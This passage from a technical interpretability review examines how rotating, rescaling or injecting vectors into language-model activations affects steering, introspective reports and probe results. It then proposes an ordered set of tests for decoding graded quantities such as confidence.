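
At the strongest setting, extra length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal value, and steering worked less well than at a setting of 0.5. At 0.3, steering achieved most of its benefit with modest damage to the model, and extra length made almost no difference.

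Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information alongside the concept. But lengthening (4, 3) to (4.8, 3.6) doesn't change the concept's share of the vector or the next module's input. It only makes the vector harder for later updates to turn. Those updates come from modules working on distorted input, so reducing their effect might limit the damage. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

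Length also mattered less with another steering method. Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at every token, then restored each token's activation to its original length, and got results very similar to plain addition.

At a fixed angle, the task scores varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across vector lengths from 0.9 to 1.2 times the original. If length set the strength of the concept, longer vectors should have produced more positive or less toxic text. However, the scores for generated text measure how many continuations were positive or non-toxic, not how positive each one was. A change from mild to strong praise would leave them unchanged, so this experiment too does not test graded quantities.

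### Rotations and rescalings of equal distance

Comparing a rotation with a rescaling requires a common measure of size. Vardhan and Teja matched the two by how far they moved the activation vector. Multiplying a vector of length r by a factor α moves it a distance of |1 − α| · r. For this to equal a chosen distance δ,

α = 1 ± δ/r

Rotation by an angle θ leaves the length at r. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between the old and new vectors is r² + r² − 2r² cos θ. Setting this equal to δ² gives

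θ = arccos(1 − δ² / 2r²)

They applied these changes to Pythia 410M at every token in each of layers 8 to 15, where vectors typically had lengths of 15 to 25. Each rotation was in a random direction, and each rescaling randomly lengthened or shortened the vector. The table shows what each distance corresponds to for a vector of length 20, and how much the model's loss rose from its normal value of 4.1.

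| Distance | Rescaling factor | Rotation | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 or 1.05 | 2.9° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.75 or 1.25 | 14.4° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 29.0° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0 or 2 | 60° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

The ratio falls partly because rotation soon raises the loss nearly as much as it can. Rotations of distance 10 already gave a loss of 11.2, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. The largest distance is also a poor test of length, because shrinking a vector of length 15 by 20 reverses its direction.

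Scale invariance probably explains much of the difference at small distances. Rotation changes the normalised input of every module, while rescaling only changes how far later updates turn the stream. For example, an update of length 5 at right angles turns a stream of length 20 by 14.0 degrees. If the stream is first rescaled to length 21, the same update turns it by 13.4 degrees, a difference of about 0.6 degrees. Rotating the original stream by the same distance of 1 changes its direction by 2.9 degrees immediately. By the final layer, vectors rotated by a distance of 5 were 3.2 times as far from their normal positions as vectors rescaled by the same distance.

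Rescaling did more harm than rotation on a test of grammar, in which the model had to give a higher probability to a sentence such as "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs". The model's normal accuracy was 89.5%. At distance 5, rescaling reduced it by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by 1.6. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles, and that length helps the model keep track of sentence structure.

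Their direct evidence for that role is weak. Tokens deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure tended to have longer vectors, but the correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounted for about 2% of the variation in length. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.04, but random changes of length would weaken any such correlation, whether or not the model used it. The random choice between lengthening and shortening could also have contributed to the errors. If the choice differed between the two sentences of a pair, it could have changed their probabilities by different amounts and hidden the small difference due to grammar.

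Vardhan and Teja also tried to repair the damage by restoring the normal outputs of every LayerNorm in the perturbed layers. This recovered 29.9% of the loss caused by rescaling and 13.7% of the loss caused by rotation. The modules in these layers should then compute their normal updates, so the remaining damage probably comes from the altered stream that passes to later layers. Restoring the attention outputs instead recovered 15.2% for rescaling and 28.4% for rotation.

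The experiments used 281 sentences, 200 grammatical pairs and five sets of random perturbations. With 200 pairs, the sampling error in accuracy is about 3 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 20.4 and 1.6. The narrow scope is a bigger problem, because subject–verb agreement was the only grammatical test and most of the results come from one family of models.

The random rotations are another limitation, because a random direction may have little to do with what the model represents. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the vector's length and its cosine with the concept fixed, and turned the rest of the vector by 0.2 radians (11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 15–21% when they turned it in random directions and by 32–43% when they turned it in directions where activations vary most. The comparison used only two runs of each kind, but it suggests that random rotations understate how much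 direction matters.

The pattern differed in other models. In OPT 1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, rotation at distance 2 again did far more damage to the loss than rescaling (32.7 times as much), but repairing attention helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama 1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation is responsible. But RMSNorm cancels length just as LayerNorm does, so this can't be the whole explanation. TinyLlama's vectors might also be shorter. Rescaling a vector of length 2 by a distance of 2 either doubles it or erases it. With only one RMSNorm model, the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

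### Rotating an activation towards an answer

Rotating an activation vector toward a useful target can also improve a model's performance. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model first wrote out its reasoning for a question. The researchers then copied activation vectors from this reasoning, one at a time, to the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer. For each question, they averaged the vectors that led to a correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't, which gave a target direction.

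They then changed the vector at the last token once, near the end of the network, before the model wrote anything. In one experiment, they kept its length and rotated it towards the target. In another, they replaced it with a vector pointing along the target and varied the new vector's length. Without any change, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 52% in Qwen.

| Vector at the last token | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
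|---|---|---|
| Rotated a quarter of the way | 54% | 56% |
| Rotated halfway | 71% | 67% |
| Rotated all the way | 85% | 86% |
| On target, a quarter of the reference length | 70% | 60% |
| On target, half the reference length | 83% | 83% |
| On target, reference length | 85% | 87% |
| On target, four times the reference length | 84% | 86% |

The reference length is the length of the average vector for successful copies. Quadrupling the vector's length from this reference moves it by three times the reference length, farther than any rotation could, yet accuracy hardly changed. Changing the direction had a much larger effect. In Llama, the average vectors for successful and unsuccessful copies were about 27 degrees apart. Rotating the vector to the successful average gave 80% accuracy, and rotating it to the unsuccessful one gave 9%. At a fixed length, a 27-degree rotation moves a vector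 by 0.47 times its length. Halving the length moves it about as far but lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

Accuracy fell when the vector had a quarter of the reference length. Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute this to the vector being too small to have its full effect. The resistance described earlier may explain this, because the updates from the remaining layers are then four times as large relative to the vector as they are at the reference length.

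These results concern whether a model reaches the right answer, which is not a graded quantity. Rotating the vector halfway gives intermediate accuracy across a set of questions, but each answer is still right or wrong. The researchers also used the correct answers to sort the copied vectors, so the target directions may partly encode the answers themselves. Each direction worked only for its own question. Averaging the directions within a task left accuracy at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than without rotation.

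### Whether models can report the strength of an injection

Researchers can also study a graded change inside a model by asking the model about it. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) added a concept's vector to the activations of two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 in one and 3 in the other. They told the model that one sentence had a stronger "injected thought" and asked which one it was. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50%.

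This comparison avoids a problem with asking whether an injection is present at all. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when asked if it detected one, but they had the same effect on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was indistinguishable from zero.

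At the best layer and strengths, the models usually picked the stronger of two injections. On abstract concepts, three Gemma 4 models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, with larger models doing better, and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, reached 100%. But averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, the two Llama models scored only 42% and 44%, and a model with 1 billion parameters scored 30%. Scores below 50% suggest that at some settings the models tended to choose the weaker injection. The injections clearly affect the models' answers, but the effect doesn't reliably increase with strength.

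Hahami and colleagues also trained the models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. The training included no questions about strength, but it raised the smallest Llama's average on the strength comparison from 30% to 52%, which is still close to guessing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model that accurately reports an injection may only have detected something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but no one edited its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule, reporting an injection whenever a vector's length passes a threshold, could produce accurate reports. By the same reasoning, a model could compare the strengths of two injections by choosing the more unusual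 vector, without representing strength as such.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models don't rely only on a vector's length to locate an injection. The task was to identify which of ten tokens had been injected with a concept vector, or to report that none had. The researchers scaled each injection to a multiple of the length of the token's own vector. Average accuracy on injected trials was 54% in Qwen3 4B, 44% in Llama 3.1 8B and 66% in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When the researchers replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance.

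This control favours the concept vectors, however, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in an earlier round, and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. But a comparison among the concepts supports the same conclusion. Those the models located more accurately produced changes that aligned better with what certain attention heads read, while the size of the changes differed less. Restoring these heads' normal outputs suppressed the model's reports that anything had been injected.

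Adding a concept vector to the residual stream changes both the stream's length and its direction, so a model's reports of the injection's strength can't show which change it uses. If the stream has length 10 and the injection is at right angles to it, a strength of 3 turns the stream by 17 degrees and lengthens it to 10.4, while a strength of 7 turns it by 35 degrees and lengthens it to 12.2. Researchers could separate the two changes by rotating one token's vector without lengthening it and multiplying another's by a constant. Because of normalisation, a model should be much worse at reporting the change in length.

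## Which decoding method suits which code

If a probe fails to predict a quantity, either the activations don't carry it or the probe is unsuited to the code. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody knows the code in advance. In synthetic activations built to carry the quantity in a known code, any failure must come from the probe.

### A test with five levels

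Suppose a quantity has five equally common levels, from 1 to 5. Here are four sets of activation vectors that carry it:

| Code | How the vector depends on the level | Vectors at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length code, four directions | level × (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0), (0, −2) |
| Length code, two directions | level × (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| Tuned code | one unit for each level | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
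| Line code | content (3, 0) or (0, 4), followed by the level | (3, 0, 2), (0, 4, 2) |

In the length codes, the direction could represent a network's top answer and the level its confidence. Every direction in those codes, and every content in the line code, is equally common at each level. The next table gives the R² of five methods. "Top minus bottom" means projecting each vector onto the average vector at level 5 minus the average at level 1. The vectors contain no noise, and each method is fitted to all of them.

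| Method | Length code, four directions | Length code, two directions | Tuned code | Line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top minus bottom | no direction | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Linear regression at unit length | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Linear regression scores zero on the four-direction length code because opposite directions cancel. Any weights that raise the prediction for (5, 0) lower it for (−5, 0), although both vectors are at level 5. Projecting onto the difference between the average vectors at the top and bottom levels also fails, because both averages are (0, 0).

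If only the two positive directions occur, adding the entries gives the level exactly, so a linear probe succeeds. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a good linear score on them doesn't rule out a length code. Rescaling the activations to unit length distinguishes a length code from a linear one here, because it removes a length code completely.

For the line code, rescaling compresses the levels but keeps most of their order. With content (3, 0), the third entry becomes 0.32, 0.55, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.86 at levels 1 to 5. With content (0, 4), it is slightly lower at every level and reaches only 0.78 at level 5, which is below the 0.80 at level 4 with content (3, 0). Of the 40 pairs of vectors with different levels, 38 stay in the right order. The R² of the third entry alone falls to 0.90, and a regression on all three entries recovers some of the loss.

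The length-only baseline gives a false positive on the line code. Its R² is 0.83 because the third entry makes the vector longer as the level rises. If the levels ran from −2 to 2, the vectors would be longest at both ends and the score would drop to zero. A correlation between length and level is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that length encodes the level.

### Linear regression and differences of averages

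The "top minus bottom" method can't tell levels 2, 3 and 4 of the tuned code apart, because all three have a projection of exactly zero. Its score of 0.80 comes entirely from the two end levels, and the rank correlation is also high (0.89) despite this. Researchers should therefore plot the projection at each level, or report how well it separates neighbouring levels.

A linear regression trained on all five levels scores 1 on both the tuned code and the line code, so it cannot distinguish them. Leaving one level out of the training data, such as level 2, can distinguish them. In the line code, the regression still predicts 2 for the missing level. In the tuned code, the unit for level 2 was never active during training, so a ridge regression gives it no weight and predicts 3.25, the average of the other four levels. When tuned ranges overlap, neighbouring units supply some information about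 the missing level, so the test needs to leave out a wider range of levels.

Comparing the steps between levels is another way to distinguish the codes. In the line code, the average vector moves in the same direction from level 1 to 2 as from 2 to 3, so the cosine between the two steps is 1. In the tuned code, the first step turns unit 1 off and unit 2 on, and the second turns unit 2 off and unit 3 on, so the cosine is −0.5. A length code needs a separate comparison for each answer, because the steps point in the same direction for a single answer but in different directions for different answers.

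Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used related measures to predict where steering works. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions put to Llama 2 7B, steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed the same way, and when the two classes separated well along the line between their averages. Braun suggests steering fails when a linear direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behaviour.

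Some line codes are unevenly spaced. If the projections for the five levels are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, linear regression has an R² of 0.87 even though the projection identifies every level. Ordinal regression also computes a single weighted sum, but it learns a threshold between each pair of neighbouring levels, so the levels need to be in order but not evenly spaced. It suits ratings such as "likely" and "almost certain". It also succeeds on the tuned code, so the tests of missing levels and steps are still needed.

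### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe receives the activations and their squares and products. On the four-direction length code, it can add the two squares to get the squared level. This orders the levels perfectly, and R² is 0.96 instead of 1 only because the squared levels (1, 4, 9, 16 and 25) are not evenly spaced.

It can also find a quantity that depends on the size of a projection but not its sign. In a 2026 interpretability puzzle, a small text classifier recognised eight properties of a sentence, and it encoded two of them, whether the sentence mentioned food and whether it mentioned a country, along nearly the same axis. The projection was positive if the sentence mentioned food and negative otherwise. It was close to zero if the sentence mentioned a country and far from zero otherwise. For example, projections of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 would mean neither, country only, both, and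 food only.

A linear probe for "country" did no better than chance, but the squared projection onto the food axis identified it almost perfectly. The vectors also tended to be shorter when the text mentioned a country. A baseline using only vector length would therefore have had some success, and would have wrongly suggested that length encoded "country", when the size of the projection onto the food axis did.

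Quadratic probes need many more weights than linear ones. With 4,096 activations, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million inputs, so it can easily memorise its training data. Keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most reduces this risk, but it can discard the axis that carries the quantity. To test for a length code, it is better to use squared length as the only input, which needs a single weight.

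### Tuning curves and encoding probes

A tuning curve shows one unit's average activation at each level. In the five-level test, each unit of the tuned code peaks at its own level, while the third entry of the line code rises steadily. Researchers who choose which units to plot by their linear correlation with the quantity can miss units tuned to the middle levels. The correlations are −0.71 and 0.71 for the units tuned to levels 1 and 5, −0.35 and 0.35 for levels 2 and 4, and zero for level 3, so choosing the two strongest would leave only units that respond at the ends of the range.

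Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the method of selecting neurons determined the apparent code for numbers. They recorded neurons in 17 language models while the models read "The number is n", for n from 1 to 40. When they selected neurons by linear correlation, they found only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily with n. When they selected by how well a quadratic curve fitted activations on held-out numbers, they found neurons in every model whose activation peaked inside the range. Such neurons made up 43% of the top 30 in Llama 3.1 70B but none of the top 30 in five of the seven Qwen models.

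A neuron whose response peaks at 17 might respond to the characters "17" rather than to the quantity. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's response curve for digits with its curve for spelled-out numbers. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the two curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70 for peaked neurons and 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. Many of the peaked neurons therefore respond at least partly to the number itself.

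A quadratic criterion can also miss neurons that respond to a single number, or to every number ending in 7, because a quadratic curve fits their responses poorly. The range of numbers tested matters too, since a neuron that peaks at 60 would seem to rise steadily in a test that stops at 40.

Peaked neurons also don't prove that the residual stream uses a tuned code. In many language models, a feedforward neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, and the product can peak at a middle level even if each reading changes linearly with the level. For example, if one reading is the level and the other is 6 minus the level, their products at levels 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Researchers who want to know which code the stream uses should measure the stream directly.

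An encoding probe predicts activations from properties, the reverse of a decoding probe, and generalises the tuning curve to all units at once. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that the two kinds of probe answer complementary questions, and notes that neuroscientists already use both. An encoding probe can compare codes directly. A model with one coefficient for the level fits the line code, and a model with a separate average for each level fits the tuned code. The four-direction length code needs an interaction between level and content, because the average activation is zero at every level.

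Motion direction in a trained video model is an example of a tuned code. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found units with smooth, wave-shaped tuning curves whose peaks covered the full circle of motion directions. The researchers also trained a series of probes, removing the activation-space directions each one used before training the next. Accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern over successive rounds, consistent with pairs of features that carry a sine and a cosine.

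Removing a direction can help to distinguish a line code from a tuned code, but the result depends on the second probe. In the five-level test, a new linear regression scores zero on both codes after the regression direction is removed. A linear classifier with five categories drops to chance (20%) on the line code, which no longer contains any information about the level, but still identifies every level in the tuned code.

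### Distances between levels

Similarity analysis, which Cacioli used for numbers, can use either Euclidean or cosine distance. Euclidean distance depends on both length and direction, while cosine distance depends only on direction, so comparing the two can reveal a length code. For a single answer, levels 1 and 5 are 4 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 apart in cosine distance. The analysis has to treat each answer separately because the average over all four directions is the same at every level.

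Cosine distance can also distort a line code. With content (3, 0), the five vectors lie at 18, 34, 45, 53 and 59 degrees to the first axis. The gaps shrink from 15 degrees to 6, although the levels are evenly spaced along the third axis. An evenly spaced quantity can therefore appear roughly logarithmically spaced, so researchers studying how models space numbers need to rule out this distortion.

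In the tuned code, every pair of levels is equally far apart, so similarity analysis shows no order. If the units' ranges overlap, neighbouring levels are closer together, but all pairs of levels with no active units in common are still equally far apart. Similarity analysis can then show that the representation has a local order, but not how to decode the level.

### Sparse autoencoder features

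Sparse autoencoder features can help distinguish the codes when individual units respond to many things at once. A line code should produce one feature whose activation rises with the level, whatever the content, while a tuned code should produce several features that are active over different ranges of the level.

A length code has no feature for the level itself. In the four-direction example, the autoencoder could learn one feature for each direction, with an activation equal to the level. The vector (−3, 0) would activate only the feature for (−1, 0), at strength 3. Since feature activations are usually nonnegative, the four add up to the level, so a linear probe can read the level from the features even though it can't from the original activations. The probe succeeds because the autoencoder includes a nonlinear step, so its success doesn't mean that the original code was linear.

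The number of features also depends partly on the method. An autoencoder may divide a smooth curve into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on its size and how strongly its training rewards sparsity. Training autoencoders of several sizes would show which boundaries between features are stable. Plotting the average of the original activations at each level of the quantity, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, can show whether the activations follow a continuous curve.

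### How preprocessing can hide or create an effect

Researchers often subtract the average activation vector before they analyse the data, which can change what length measures. In the two-direction length code, the overall average is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it turns (1, 0) into (−0.5, −1.5) and (2, 0) into (0.5, −1.5), so levels 1 and 2 now have the same length. If the five levels lie on a line with no other content, subtracting the average gives lengths of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so length then measures how far a level is from the middle one.

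Scaling the coordinates can matter even more. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied how well language models' numerical ratings of states such as happiness match their activations. To find a direction for happiness, they told a model to be happy or sad and took the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers. In Gemma 3 models, where one coordinate holds a large share of the variance, the unscaled difference worked poorly on new texts. The separation between the two poles collapsed or even changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

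A coordinate can cause this even if it carries no information about happiness. Suppose such a coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, while a useful coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and differs by 2 between happy and sad answers. With 20 independent answers of each kind, chance alone will typically make the averages of the useless coordinate differ by about 30. The difference of averages might then be (30, 2), which points almost entirely along the useless coordinate, so the sign of the result on new texts would depend largely on chance.

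Martorell and Bianchi solved this by dividing each entry of the difference by that coordinate's variance. In the example, (30, 2) becomes (0.003, 2), so the useful coordinate now has the larger weight. They used the variance within each pole because the total variance also includes the difference between happy and sad answers, and dividing by it would reduce the weight of coordinates that carry the quantity.

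The choice of token at which to measure activations can also create an effect. Martorell and Bianchi measured projections onto the same directions before and after asking eight models for a rating. The question moved the projection by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as far. The rating was only weakly associated with the projection before the question (0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of projection, depending on the state) and more strongly with the projection after it (0.09 to 0.33). Researchers who measured only after the question could mistake an effect of the question for a state the model was already in.

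### Controls for probe scores

Shuffling the labels shows what score a probe can reach by chance. A researcher assigns the levels to the inputs at random, repeats the whole analysis and scores the new probe on held-out data. Wu and colleagues did this for probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of cities. Across the 17 models, the probes trained on the real labels had an R² of 0.43 to 0.68, and those trained on shuffled labels had an R² close to zero.

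Shuffling labels across the whole dataset can't detect confounds, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the topic. If harder questions tend to be about chemistry, a probe that detects chemistry will score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels only within each topic preserves the link between label and topic, so the shuffled score measures how much the topic alone contributes.

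Scores on the training data are especially misleading when a probe has many weights. Cacioli's probe fitted its 26 numbers perfectly, but it would have done so in any shuffled order, so its score could not help to choose a layer. Cacioli instead required the main direction of variation to correlate with the logarithm of the number at above 0.80. Scores are also misleading when neurons are selected and tested on the same data. Wu and colleagues measured how well the most selective neurons in one model separated a concept from other text. The separation fell from about 6 standard deviations on the data used to select the neurons to about 2 on new data.

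Even a good held-out score may reflect information that is plain from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes, with floors based on short sequences of letters or words in the text. With a floor of 0.61 and the ceiling set to 1, probes for the coordinates of places around the world recovered 63–77% of the range between them. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, which borough names and numbers in the text could explain. In the Othello network described earlier, predicting each stone's colour from who placed it, ignoring later colour changes, was 80% accurate. That is enough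 to explain the linear probe's score on black and white stones, but not its much higher score on "my stone" and "your stone".

A model may represent a quantity even when the text alone predicts it well. In one case, text predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status with 92–98% accuracy, and the main probes scored 94–98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them.

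The ceiling, or best possible R², matters when researchers compare data sets. Garg trained small transformers to combine several noisy studies, which requires weighting each study by its precision, and probed them for the total precision. The R² was 0.64 on one kind of data, where the ceiling was 0.82, and 0.40 on another, where the ceiling was 0.47. The share recovered was 78% on the first and 82% on the second, so the lower R² does not show that the model had become worse at representing certainty.

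Testing on new topics is a stronger control because it makes surface clues less useful. Garg's text classifier was 97–99% accurate at classifying statements about which of two numbers is larger as true or false. When trained on those statements and tested on translations between Spanish and English, it fell to chance (49%), while the published probes reached 97%. For a graded quantity, each topic should include examples at every level, or the probe may learn to distinguish topics instead of levels.

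Studies of vector length also need matched tokens, because word frequency and position both affect length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* shows that mixing the early tokens of a prompt with later ones greatly increases the spread of lengths. The best comparison uses the same word at the same position and layer in a high-confidence context and a low-confidence one.

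Martorell and Bianchi tested specificity by also comparing each rating with the directions for other states. The rating was most strongly associated with its own state's direction in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A similar test for confidence could use directions for fluency, familiarity and formality.

### Testing whether the model uses the quantity

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information a probe decodes. Ritchie and colleagues explain that a linear classifier can succeed by using any difference between conditions. For example, fMRI classifiers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from V1, although a voxel is generally too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode orientation. One proposed explanation is that the classifiers rely on activity caused by the edges of the image.

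An intervention has to match the suspected code. For a length code it should scale the whole vector, for a line code it should add a vector along the line, and for a tuned code it should replace the pattern for one level with the pattern for another. In the five-level test, adding half the top-minus-bottom difference to the tuned vector for level 2 gives (−0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0.5). A linear probe predicts level 4 from this vector, but the real pattern for level 4 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A probe therefore can't confirm that an intervention has produced the intended state, and the evidence has to come from the model's output.

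Comparing steering across models requires a common scale for the strength of the intervention. Wu and colleagues found that their unscaled steering vectors were between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream in different Qwen3 models. With a fixed multiplier, steering seemed more effective in larger models. When they scaled every vector to a fraction of the stream's length and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, they found no significant trend, although the data were still consistent with a moderate one. The effect also rose and then fell as the strength increased, so testing only one strength could miss a graded response.

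Steering along random vectors of the same length shows how large an effect any disturbance of that size would have. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi compared steering along their four directions with steering along 20 random ones. Only four of the eight effects were larger than the effect of every random direction.

### An order of tests

For a quantity such as confidence or difficulty, the order of the tests matters because some results are hard to interpret without others:

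1. Choose one definition of the quantity, then collect at least five levels of it. Vary the content at every level, and match the tokens and their positions.
2. Predict the level from the text alone. If this works as well as any probe could, collect new data before analysing activations.
3. Average the raw activations at each level, separately for each content. Plot the lengths, the steps between levels and the tuning curves before centring or scaling anything.
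4. Fit linear probes to the raw vectors, the unit-length vectors and the lengths alone, and score them on new topics. Then leave out whole levels.
5. If the linear probes fail, try squared length, then a small quadratic probe or a classifier with one category for each level. Use the shuffled-label control here too, since these probes have more ways to fit noise.
6. Intervene in the way the suspected code requires, with intermediate levels as targets and random vectors of equal length as controls. Set the strength on one group of examples and measure the effect on another.
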